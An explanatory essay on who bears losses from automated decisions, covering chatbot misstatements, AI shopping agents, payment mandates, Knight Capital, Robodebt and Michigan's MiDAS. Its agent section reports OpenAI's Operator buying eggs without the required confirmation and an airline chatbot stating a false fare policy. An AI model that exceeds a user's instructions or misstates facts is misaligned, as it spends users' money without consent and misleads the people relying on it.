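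The chatbot's false statement about the policy was, in Searle's terms, a representative. The tribunal awarded damages for negligent misrepresentation, which compensate a person for relying on a false statement but don't make the statement true. It did not treat the chatbot's statement as a declaration that granted the reduced fare.

The distinction between a binding promise and a misleading statement probably made little difference to Moffatt, who ended up with roughly the reduced fare, but it would matter if the chatbot had described a policy of free flights for a year. A customer with a binding promise could claim the value of the flights, while a customer who had only been misled could claim what she lost by believing the chatbot, which might be nothing. The airline could also defend itself against the misled customer's claim by showing that it had tested the chatbot carefully, which is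 usually no defence to a breach of contract.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

In February 2025 the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an AI agent from OpenAI, to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery and fees, without asking him. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before a purchase, but the safeguard failed.

The law already has rules for human agents who exceed their instructions. If a café owner privately tells her buyer to spend no more than $400 and he orders $4,000 worth of coffee, the order still binds her if she made him appear to have the authority, for example by letting him place all her orders. Lawyers call this apparent authority. If she did nothing to create that appearance, the supplier can't hold her to the order, but it can usually sue the buyer for claiming authority he lacked.

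Apparent authority carries over fairly well to software. A shop that receives an ordinary order from Fowler's account can't see what he told Operator, so it can treat the order as his. (Whether he could get the payment reversed is a separate question.) If the agent had told the shop his spending limit when it ordered, the shop couldn't treat a purchase above that limit as his. The supplier's claim against the agent does not carry over, because software has no money and nobody can sue it.

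Courts seem to have decided little about such purchases, perhaps because most are too small to be worth a lawsuit. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent that shops on Amazon for its users, but the dispute is about whether the agent may use the site, not about who pays for something the user didn't want. A more relevant California statute, AB 316, has been in force since January 2026. It prevents people who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or could not have foreseen it, so the statute doesn't settle how to divide the loss among them.

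UNCITRAL's guide starts from the principle that the user bears the risk. She chose the agent, gave it the task and benefits when it works, and she can set limits that the seller can't see. If she could cancel every purchase her agent got wrong, she would have little reason to set those limits carefully, and sellers would have little reason to deal with agents.

Sellers should bear the loss when the error is obvious, as under Article 8. A roaster who sees an order for 2,000 kilos from a small café can avoid most of the harm by sending one message before he ships. But requiring him to question every slightly unusual order would eliminate much of the saving from automation.

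The case for making the developer pay is that only the developer can fix a fault for all users at once, and it can spread the cost among them. However, it doesn't know what each user wants, and it would have to cover losses caused by users' own vague instructions. The Model Law leaves users' claims against the developer to other law, and the developer's terms often restrict those claims. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, cover software but not purely financial losses, so they would not help someone who had paid too much for eggs.

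In a July 2025 discussion paper, the Law Commission of England and Wales raised the more radical idea that some AI systems could have legal personality. A supplier could then sue the agent itself. But the agent could pay only from money set aside for it, so legislators would still have to decide whether users or developers should contribute.

The best rule is probably to hold the user to the purchase unless the seller should have noticed the error, and to make the developer reimburse her if the agent failed to do something the developer had promised. A user who writes "get some coffee" and receives too much should pay for it herself. If she set a spending limit and the agent ignored it, the developer should reimburse her. Under this rule, the shop would keep Fowler's $31, and OpenAI would owe him most of it.

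## Payments and trades executed by software agents

Payment law determines whether Geoffrey Fowler could get back the $31 spent on the eggs. The contract obliged him to pay, but the money moved because someone issued a payment order and a chain of banks acted on it. A payment order works as a declaration, and the banks don't check whether the purchase is sensible. So it matters when an order takes effect and who can reverse it.

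### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a runner asks her AI agent to buy trail-running shoes when the price falls below $100, and lets it use her credit card. The purchase goes through seven steps.

| Step | What happens | Effect on the money |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The runner tells the agent what to buy and sets limits | None |
| Agent's choice | The agent finds a pair for $92 and fills a cart | None |
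| Authentication | The card company checks that the request comes from her or from software she has approved | None |
| Authorisation | The issuer, the bank that gave her the card, approves the charge | The issuer reserves $92 of her credit |
| Clearing | The shop's bank submits the charge, and the card network calculates what each bank owes | The issuer owes the shop's bank |
| Settlement | The issuer pays the shop's bank, which credits the shop | The money changes hands |
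| Dispute | She complains, and the issuer may claim the money back | A new payment may go the other way |

Money legally changes hands at settlement, usually a day or two after the purchase. After that, neither the buyer's bank nor the shop's can ordinarily recall the transfer between them. The buyer's debt to the shop may end sooner. In 1988 the English Court of Appeal held that drivers who had bought petrol with a charge card had paid in full, even though the card company collapsed before it paid the garages.

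Under EU and UK law, a payer can't revoke a card payment once she has given the shop her consent to it. If her agent gives that consent for her, she may lose the chance to stop the payment before she knows about it. To get her money back, she would then have to rely on the shop to refund her voluntarily or dispute the payment.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in the United States on 13 November 2026, avoids this problem by asking the user to approve every purchase. The user sees the items, the total and the card, then confirms with a fingerprint or face scan, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet That Allows AI Agents To Pay For You* (2026). The card network then creates a token, a substitute card number that hides the real one from the agent and the shop. The shop still has to confirm the order before it is complete, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet,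 Lets AI Agents Make Purchases*.

OpenAI expects users to later delegate whole purchases to agents, within limits such as a spending cap or a time period, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, letting AI agents pay for purchases*. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, welcomes this because he sees an agent that needs approval for each purchase as only "a faster checkout button". But if the user doesn't approve the cart, the shop and the bank need other evidence of what the user allowed.

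### What a signed mandate records

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, supplies this evidence through mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, and any later change to the text invalidates it. The current version, 0.2, added support for purchases made in the user's absence. *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*, published by The Paypers, reports that Google released this version in April 2026 and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its work on passkeys.

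AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how such a purchase works. The runner signs two "open" mandates before she leaves. One lists the acceptable shops and items, and the other sets the budget and the card. The screen she signs on must run on deterministic code, with no language model involved. The mandates name her agent's key so that no other agent can use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.

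When the agent finds the shoes for $92, the shop signs the cart. The agent then signs two "closed" mandates for that cart and that amount. Each contains a hash, a short code calculated from the cart's contents, so swapping the shoes or changing the price would break the match. The company that holds her card details checks the payment against her budget and issues a token, and the shop checks the cart against her list. Deterministic code must do these checks too, because the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker. Signed receipts complete the record, which the parties can use as evidence in a dispute.

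The checks enforce exactly what the user has listed. In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a mandate calls for one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks. A cart with both pairs of shoes or without socks fails. But the checks can't establish whether shoes are good for trail running unless somebody has listed the suitable models.

The agent usually drafts the mandates, and the user only approves them. Suppose the agent misunderstands the runner and lists road shoes. She glances at the screen and approves the purchase with her thumbprint. Her signature now proves that she authorised road shoes and counts as evidence against her, even though the agent made the mistake. Most shoppers will check much less carefully than the radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions from an AI system.

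AP2 has seen little use. Lumar, a company that tracks such standards, had found no verified deployment by an outside company as of 28 July 2026. Mastercard has gone slightly further with Verifiable Intent, a compatible standard it developed with Google. An agent used it in a live transaction to buy a cup of coffee on a consumer's recorded instructions, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments*. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that American Express published its own framework in October but had no live integrations.

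### Authorised but wrong

Payment law mainly protects people against payments they didn't authorise, such as those made by a thief. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* summarises the American rules, which differ by type of payment. Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumer accounts. If a consumer gives her credentials to an agent, its transfers are presumed to be authorised, even when they exceed what she intended. She can prevent further transfers by telling the bank that the agent no longer has her permission. Under Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, a payment is authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. For wire transfers and business payments, a bank that follows an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith can generally treat an order as binding on its customer, even if nobody authorised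 it.

In the EU and the UK, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way she and her bank agreed. If she didn't, the bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day. Banks must also authenticate most online payments with at least two kinds of proof, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. This is difficult if an agent chooses the shop a week after the payer scans her fingerprint, because she doesn't yet know the payee when she scans it. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* suggests some solutions, including an existing exemption for merchants the payer has put on a trusted list, but whether they are sufficient will depend on how each system obtains consent.

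Suppose the runner asked for trail shoes and her agent bought road shoes for $92. Her bank can reply that she authorised the agent to pay and that the price was within her limit, and the shop can reply that it delivered what the agent ordered. Both are right, so neither the rules on unauthorised payments nor those on defective performance clearly give her a remedy.

If an agent makes a mistaken purchase with a credit card, the user may still have a remedy, because American law lets cardholders dispute charges for goods they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. According to Mondaq, the merchant will probably bear the loss in practice, which seems hard on a shop that filled its order correctly. Regulation E gives debit card users no equivalent right, so the outcome can depend on which card the agent used.

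EU and UK law provides another partial remedy. A payer can reclaim an authorised card payment within eight weeks if she hadn't agreed to an exact amount and the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected. This might help if an agent with no budget paid four times the usual price, but not if it bought the wrong shoes at a normal price.

Wagman would decide in advance who bears such losses, for example by assigning them to whoever can prevent them most cheaply. A New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). American Express has promised to cover some agent errors. Its terms, set out in *The next generation of commerce*, require that the agent be registered and have sent the company the customer's authenticated instructions,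 and that the customer first try to return the goods.

Signed instructions make it easy to show that an agent ignored a limit, but they are much less useful for showing that it misunderstood a request. In Mondaq's *Who Said 'Buy'?*, a consumer asks for the best deal on running shoes and receives a pair she would never have chosen. The promise, which applies "in the future", would probably cover her if her signed instructions said trail shoes and the agent bought road shoes. If the agent had already written "road shoes" into the instructions, the purchase would match the record and she would have no claim. She might also get nothing if they asked only for the "best" shoes, because the promise may exclude instructions that nobody can verify.

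### Card payments and blockchain transfers

If the runner disputes the charge and her issuer accepts the complaint, the issuer can use the card network to take the money back from the shop's bank, which recovers it from the shop. This procedure, called a chargeback, leaves the original settlement in place and creates a second payment in the opposite direction. The shop can contest it by sending evidence. Card networks commonly allow about 120 days for a dispute. Chargebacks work because every bank in the network has agreed to honour such claims. If the shop has gone out of business, its bank usually has to absorb the loss.

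A blockchain is a shared ledger maintained by many computers, with no such agreement behind it. Whoever holds the secret key to an account can order a transfer from it. An extension to AP2 lets agents pay this way from crypto wallets, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The agent signs the transfer, and the computers add it to the ledger. People often treat a Bitcoin payment as final once five more blocks of transactions have followed the one containing it, which takes about an hour. To reverse the payment after that, someone would have to rewrite the ledger faster than everyone else extends it.

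The recipient can still send the money back, and a court can order him to. But no bank can take it from his account, and a court order does little against a seller nobody can identify. However, the issuers of some digital dollars can freeze them, and a buyer can use an escrow program that holds the money until the goods arrive. The exchange Quoine could cancel B2C2's trades the next day because it kept its customers' balances in its own records.

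Irreversible payments also have advantages. An agent might buy a single web page of data for a cent, and no seller could afford to handle disputes over such small sums. But a buyer who can't reverse a payment has to catch any error before paying. Instant bank transfers have a similar problem, because they settle within seconds and have no general chargeback procedure.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

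Share trades are also hard to undo, and software can make millions of them before anyone intervenes. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software update. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American securities markets, described the failure in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

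Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 the firm moved the code that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and nobody tested the function again. In July 2012, a technician copied new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. The new code reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg.

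When customer orders with that flag reached the eighth server, it sent small orders without tracking whether it had bought or sold enough. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion that it didn't own. Its losses eventually came to about $10 million per minute of trading. Nearly all the trades stood because the orders were real and came from a licensed broker. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, whose prices had moved by 30% or more.

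Staff at Knight could have noticed the problem before the market opened, when an internal system sent them 97 emails about a Power Peg error, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Senior employees later saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block an order, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. While the orders continued, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

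A pre-trade limit would have blocked any order that took Knight past a set exposure. A stop control would have disconnected the router while the engineers looked for the fault. The SEC's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) requires brokers with direct access to a market to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders above preset credit or capital thresholds. The chief executive must certify the controls every year. Knight paid $12 million in the first case brought under the rule (SEC press release, 2013). EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

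Knight had checks on incoming orders, but they came before the router, where the fault was. A limit has to operate after the last component that can go wrong. For an AI agent, a budget written into its instructions is a weak limit, because the agent may misread or ignore it. Operator's confirmation step failed to stop the purchase of Fowler's eggs. If a bank or card company refuses payments above the budget, the limit doesn't depend on the agent.

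### The largest loss under a spending mandate

Suppose a café owner lets a software agent buy supplies with her card. The card company blocks any payment over $200 and any payment that would bring the day's total above $500, and it requires her approval for any payment over $100.

In the worst case, the agent malfunctions immediately and everything it buys is worthless. It can make five $100 payments a day without asking her, so the most she can lose over seven days is 7 × $500 = $3,500. The approval threshold doesn't reduce this figure, because the agent can split its spending into payments too small to need approval. The per-payment cap doesn't reduce it either.

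The threshold starts to matter if she also limits the number of payments. Let *T* be the number of days, *D* the daily cap, *A* the approval threshold and *n* the number of payments allowed each day. If she approves nothing, the largest loss is

*L* = *T* × min(*D*, *n* × *A*).

With three payments a day, this gives 7 × $300 = $2,100. But if she approves every request without reading it, the per-payment cap of $200 replaces *A* in the formula. Three such payments would come to $600, which exceeds the daily cap of $500, so the largest loss is again 7 × $500 = $3,500. Checking her account every evening would protect her more, because if she can stop the agent on the first day, *T* is 1 and she loses at most $500, whatever she has approved.

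How the limits are enforced can change these figures. If the mandate ran from noon on Monday to noon the following Monday, it would cover eight calendar dates, and a cap that resets at midnight would allow $4,000. Simultaneous requests could also exceed the cap. With $100 left for the day, two requests for $100 could both pass if the system checks each before recording the other. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes to prevent this by reserving the amount against both the individual and the total limit before issuing a single-use credential. AP2 forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it receives a rejection of the previous one, but relies on the agent to obey.

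Spending caps also do not limit what the agent can agree to. If it signs a one-year contract for a $90 monthly subscription, the first payment passes every check, but the owner may owe another $990 over the remaining eleven months.

### Checking the law before a payment takes effect

Some researchers want systems to check the legal basis of an agent's act as well as the amount. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering each AI system and linking it to a person or company legally responsible for it. A machine-readable legal instrument would set out what the system may do and could incorporate applicable legislation and court decisions. Software would check each act against this instrument as it happens, and that person or company could revoke the system's authority. *Mandato* (2026) describes a narrower design, in which software enforces signed mandates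 before an agent acts and keeps a record that nobody can secretly alter.

Checks like these could work well for conditions with definite answers. Before the café's agent pays a supplier, software can confirm that the supplier isn't on a sanctions list and that the owner hasn't revoked the agent's permission. It is much harder to check whether a contract term is unfair or a price is misleading. A language model could assess these questions, but it might misread the law just as the agent misread the runner, and a court could later disagree.

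Neither proposal has much evidence behind it yet. *Mandato* offers a plan for evaluating its design rather than results, and Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation as an open question. They also list participants outside the framework as a limitation. This is a serious problem for payments because an agent that can't pay through a checked system may be able to use an unchecked one. A check that is too strict also causes losses. If it wrongly blocks a rent payment, the tenant falls behind on rent even though she had the money and told her agent to pay.

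## Correcting wrong automated declarations

A cardholder whose AI agent buys the wrong shoes can sometimes get the money back through her bank. Someone who receives a wrong official decision has to get an agency, tribunal or court to undo it, and the decision usually applies until they do.

Suppose a welfare agency wrongly records that a woman has moved abroad. If nobody has acted on the record, a clerk can correct it and no harm is done. But if the agency has cancelled her benefit because of it, her payments may not resume for months, even if she goes to the office the next morning. The cancellation stands unless she finds out who can reverse it, applies before a deadline and proves where she lives.

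Making decisions binding until someone reverses them lets people rely on them. A builder couldn't rely on a permit if any neighbour who thought it was a mistake could ignore it. This works tolerably as long as most decisions are right and most people who receive a wrong one complain. But an automated system can repeat one mistake thousands of times, and many of the people affected will never complain.

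### Void and voidable decisions

A void decision, a misfire in Austin's terms, never had any legal effect. A voidable decision takes effect and stays in force until someone with the power to annul it does so. If nobody challenges it in time, it usually becomes as secure as a correct one.

Under Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, most unlawful decisions are voidable. A decision is void only if it has an especially serious and obvious defect, or one of a few listed defects, such as not identifying the issuing authority. Otherwise the recipient usually has a month to object.

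Australian courts treat more decisions as void. In *Bhardwaj*, a High Court case from 2002, a tribunal upheld the cancellation of a student's visa after he missed his hearing. The tribunal had overlooked a fax explaining that he was ill. It later heard him and decided in his favour, and the government objected that it had no power to decide twice. The High Court held that the first decision was legally no decision, because the student had not had his hearing. He therefore kept his visa because of the same idea that had led Pintarich to lose his waiver.

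A person who receives a decision usually can't tell whether it is void. The English judge Lord Radcliffe said in 1956 that an unlawful order "bears no brand of invalidity upon its forehead". If she ignores a demand for money and a court later finds it valid, she owes the money and perhaps a penalty, so she has to challenge the demand even if it is void. The fact that it is void helps her mainly later. She may be able to rely on it after the deadline for a challenge has passed, or as a defence if the agency sues her, and the agency has no right to keep any money it collected.

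### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to find people it had overpaid in welfare. Benefits for students and the unemployed depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only what an employer had paid them over a year. When those records didn't match the welfare agency's and the person didn't supply payslips, the software divided the annual income evenly among the fortnights and recalculated the benefit.

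A simplified example shows what goes wrong. Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $100. A man earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims nothing. He then loses his job, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights, and correctly receives $500 in each.

His income for the year is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. With that income, his benefit would have been

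$500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50.

The software therefore calculates an overpayment of $450 for each of the 13 fortnights when he was out of work, a total of $5,850, although he owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but people who claim benefits for part of a year usually do so because their income has changed.

Staff could previously ask employers for payslips when the records didn't match. Robodebt left this work to recipients, who had to find records that might be several years old. Under Australian law, a welfare debt exists because the government overpaid someone, and an official can't create one by announcing it. The notices were therefore false claims rather than successful declarations. But the government collected the money as if the debts were real, by reducing people's later benefits or taking their tax refunds.

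The department took a refund of about $1,700 from Deanna Amato toward a supposed debt of $2,754. After she went to court, it obtained her actual records and found that she owed $1.48. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaging had given it no proper basis for demanding the money.

Some tribunal members had reached this conclusion much earlier. In 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department accepted the results for those people and continued to use averaging for everyone else. It didn't appeal to the tribunal's higher level, which would have published its decision.

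When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had claimed about $1.76 billion from some 433,000 people without a lawful basis, and had collected $751 million. The government refunded what it had collected, dropped the remaining claims and paid another $112 million, or less than $300 a person. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million, after a Royal Commission uncovered new evidence of what officials knew.

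The commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the plan might be unlawful, and that the proposal ministers later approved left out this warning. It heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices. The scheme's software was far simpler than any AI system, since it did little more than divide and subtract. Its errors lasted because officials kept using a method they had reason to doubt, and because they responded to each complaint by correcting only that person's debt.

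### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to look for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported. When it found one, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the claimant no longer checked. If claimants didn't answer within ten days, or chose certain answers, the software could issue a finding of fraud without any employee reviewing the case. They then owed the benefit plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, with interest. Like Robodebt, MiDAS sometimes spread people's income evenly over a period that included weeks in which they had not earned it.

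The 93% error rate often quoted for MiDAS comes from a review of 22,427 cases in which the software had found fraud on its own. The agency reversed 20,965 of them. A fuller review, which the agency finished in 2017, found that 85% of 40,195 such cases were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 cases in which an employee had been involved in the finding. These percentages are shares of fraud findings, not of all unemployment claims. Employees may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap between 85% and 44% doesn't show how many errors they prevented.

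The agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and eventually refunded about $21 million. Also in 2015, claimants brought a class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. The state argued that they had sued too late and that they couldn't claim damages for a breach of Michigan's constitution. The state's Supreme Court largely rejected the first argument in 2019 and rejected the second in 2022, by four votes to three. The claimants had needed seven years just to establish that they could seek damages, although the agency had by then admitted that most of the findings were wrong. Michigan then agreed to pay $20 million.

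### How uncorrected errors add up

An error rate alone doesn't show how many people have to live with a wrong decision. Let *N* be the number of decisions, *e* the share that are wrong, and *u* the share of wrong decisions that nobody ever corrects. The number of people left with a wrong decision is

*W* = *N* × *e* × *u*.

Suppose officials make 200,000 decisions a year and get 5% wrong, but most of the people affected complain, so only 40% of the errors remain. Then *W*, the number of wrong decisions left uncorrected, is 200,000 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 4,000. Now suppose the agency replaces the officials with software that gets only 2% wrong, but people find its decisions harder to question, so 95% of the errors remain. *W* is then 200,000 × 0.02 × 0.95 = 3,800. The software makes 60% fewer errors, but the number left uncorrected falls by only 5%.

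These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out how serious each error is and how long a correction takes. Still, the example shows why an agency shouldn't treat a low number of appeals as evidence that its system works. Someone who doesn't know how the software calculated his debt has little basis for an appeal, and someone who received too much money has no reason to file one.

Another Australian welfare system illustrates the problem. Parliament changed the law in 2022 so that officials had to consider a job seeker's circumstances before cancelling payments. Nobody updated the software, which went on cancelling payments automatically. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* reports that this affected 9,642 people and that the agencies' quality checks missed it for over two years. External lawyers noticed the error in September 2023 while advising on something else,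 according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*. The department took almost ten more months to pause the cancellations.

### The aged care assessment tool

Australia's newest dispute is over home care for older people. Since November 2025, an assessor has interviewed each applicant and entered the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then sets the level of funding and another sets the person's priority in the queue. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) says the tool uses a rules-based algorithm, so, like Robodebt, it doesn't depend on machine learning.

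Australia's aged care funding has eight levels, from $10,731 to $78,106 a year. An error of one level can cost a person between $5,300 and $20,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. Experts estimated how much support people would need based on their answers, but the article found no published evidence that anyone had checked these estimates against the care people turned out to need.

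An assessor who thinks the result is wrong can't change it. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, complained in The New Daily's *We said ‘never again’ after Robodebt* that the department's internal reviewers and the tribunal can't change it either. She said they can only order another assessment and have the software decide again.

A new assessment helps if the assessor made a mistake, for example by recording that a man who needs a wheelchair can walk unaided. It doesn't help if the algorithm gives too little weight to dementia, because fixed rules give the same result for the same answers. The wait for a new assessment can also be long. ANAO reports that about 113,150 people were waiting for one in October 2025, for an average of 53.5 days.

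The department has suggested that assessors are at fault when the tool gives a wrong result. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* objects that the department also forbids them to correct the result. A conscientious assessor who can change the answers she enters but not the result may be tempted to exaggerate a client's difficulties until the tool produces the funding she thinks he needs. That would make the records less accurate and the tool's errors harder to find.

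In July 2026, iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported evidence to a Senate inquiry that 834 people had asked for an internal review. The department had completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. If it continued at about that pace, roughly 1% of people or fewer asked for a review. Nearly everyone may have received a fair result, but frail people who don't know how the tool scored them are also unlikely to appeal.

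The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, reported on the tool on 26 October 2026. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and he recommended letting officials substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes one complaint in the report, from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and substantial needs. The system gave her a wait of ten to eleven months.

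The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, so *e* remains unknown. As with the radiologists, whether reviewers using the proposed override would remove more errors than they add depends on how often the system is wrong. The department also argues that a standard method shares limited funding consistently. An override could weaken that consistency if assessors use it mostly for people with persistent relatives.

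But these arguments support controlling the override, for example by requiring written reasons and checking a sample. They don't justify leaving a woman with funding that the assessor, the reviewer and the tribunal all agree is wrong.

### Australia's proposed safeguards

The Robodebt commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor and audit them. The government accepted both recommendations but has not implemented either. It consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026 it listed a framework for federal agencies among its AI safety priorities and gave the work to the Attorney-General (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*). In September the Attorney-General's Department was still consulting.

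Kate Chaney MP introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. It would require agencies to assess the risks before automating a decision, tell people when software had decided their case, and explain the result. It would also let officials override high-risk decisions, generally prohibit automating discretionary judgements, and create a public register of systems, which the Ombudsman could audit. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is preparing its own rules, according to Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026). OPAX's tracking page, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), lists no stage after the day she introduced it.

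Other changes would apply only to aged care. The Senate passed a bill to ensure that the assessment tool supports professional judgement instead of replacing it, but the House of Representatives had not passed the bill by July. In November a Senate committee again called for a law that lets people override the algorithm during an assessment, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

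The government prefers a narrower solution. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports that the government announced a procedure in July for assessors to refer wrong results to the department, but that the Ombudsman doubted this would be enough. EconoTimes reports that a review process for exceptional circumstances should open in January 2027, and that the government will publish an independent review of the algorithms in the first half of that year.

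A procedure for referring exceptional cases is better than none, but whoever defines "exceptional" decides how much it helps. If the algorithm underestimates dementia, it may make the same mistake in thousands of cases that are ordinary rather than exceptional.

### Which remedies reach which errors

The man with the false debt of $5,850 can't challenge it until he knows about it. A letter sent to an old address may not reach him, which happened to many people in Michigan. A letter that gives only the total isn't much more help, because he may assume that the department has records he has forgotten. If the letter also explains that the department assumed he earned $1,000 every fortnight, he can see the mistake immediately.

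Explanations are less useful when the calculation is complicated. Few applicants for aged care could tell whether the algorithm gave their answers the right weight. *Use of Automated Decision-Making by Government* (Sacher and Santow, 2025) proposes that people entitled to reasons should also be able to get a technical explanation that an expert could check. An advocacy group could compare the explanations from a hundred cases and find a fault common to those cases, even though one pensioner may have no use for a technical explanation.

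Even a person who has been given good reasons still needs an official who can change the result. That official should look at the person's payslips or bank statements before the software's figure, since people tend to defer to an answer they have already seen. She also needs the power to substitute her own decision, which the aged care reviewers apparently lack. But human reconsideration corrects only the cases that people bring, and Carney's rulings show how little it can do for everyone else.

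The man may lose his tax refund before reconsideration ends. A rule that suspends the decision while he challenges it would prevent this. In Germany, an objection generally suspends the decision, except for taxes and similar charges. But some people will object only to delay paying, and an agency that keeps paying a benefit during a dispute may never recover the money if it wins. When the alleged debt is years old, delay seems to do little harm, since the government can wait a few more months. An applicant who was refused care would need provisional funding, because suspending the refusal doesn't give her the care.

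An agency can also decide in advance to suspend the system itself if staff checking a random sample find more than a certain share of wrong results. The software would then issue no decisions until someone found the cause. Officials would not have to choose between admitting a mistake and letting it continue, as they did for ten months with the job seekers' payments.

Bulk reversal is the only one of these remedies that helps people who never complain. If one faulty rule caused all the errors, the agency can find every case in which the software applied it and reverse them together, which can bring *u* in the formula close to zero. A human official's scattered mistakes would have to be found one at a time, so automation has an advantage here, provided that the agency has kept records of how the software reached each result. The government used bulk reversal when it refunded the Robodebt money.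 This probably cancelled some debts for real overpayments, but identifying them would have meant asking hundreds of thousands of people for their old payslips again.

Reversing favourable decisions in bulk would be much harsher. If a program wrongly granted 10,000 pensions, most of the pensioners will have spent the money in good faith, so the agency should usually correct only future payments.

A legislature can also make past decisions lawful by changing the law retrospectively. In 2025 the Australian government proposed to do this for another method of spreading wages over time, which agencies had used in welfare cases until 2020, and to offer up to $600 to people affected by the method. This saves agencies from recalculating very old cases, but it also takes away people's right to argue that the calculation was unlawful.

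None of these measures makes up for the harm done while the wrong decision was in force. A refund gives the man his $5,850 back but doesn't cover the interest on a loan he took out to pay it, or the months he spent worrying. Compensation can cover some of this, if he can get it. Sacher and Santow would require agencies to notify everyone affected by an automated error, which would at least tell people that they might have a claim. In March 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Government agencies unfair and unreasonable in administering financial remedies* criticised how agencies handle such claims. A fixed payment for each month that an unlawful decision stayed in force would spare people from having to prove their losses, and each month of delay would cost the agency money.

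## Arguments for and against delegating the power to bind

A legislature can give software the authority that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel found missing in chatbots, so the question is whether it should. It can let software make binding decisions and pay for appeals and refunds when they are wrong, or it can bar software from making them.

### Cheaper and faster decisions

Suppose an employer owes a cleaner €900 in wages. If a lawyer would cost her more than that and the court would take a year, she will probably give up, so her alternative to a ruling by software is no ruling. Nevada planned to use AI to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025). The software would recommend a result based on the hearing transcript and the documents, and a human referee would sign the decision. Crootof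 (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*, reported that an Estonian team was designing a system to decide claims of up to €7,000, with an appeal to a human judge. Estonia's justice ministry later denied having such a project.

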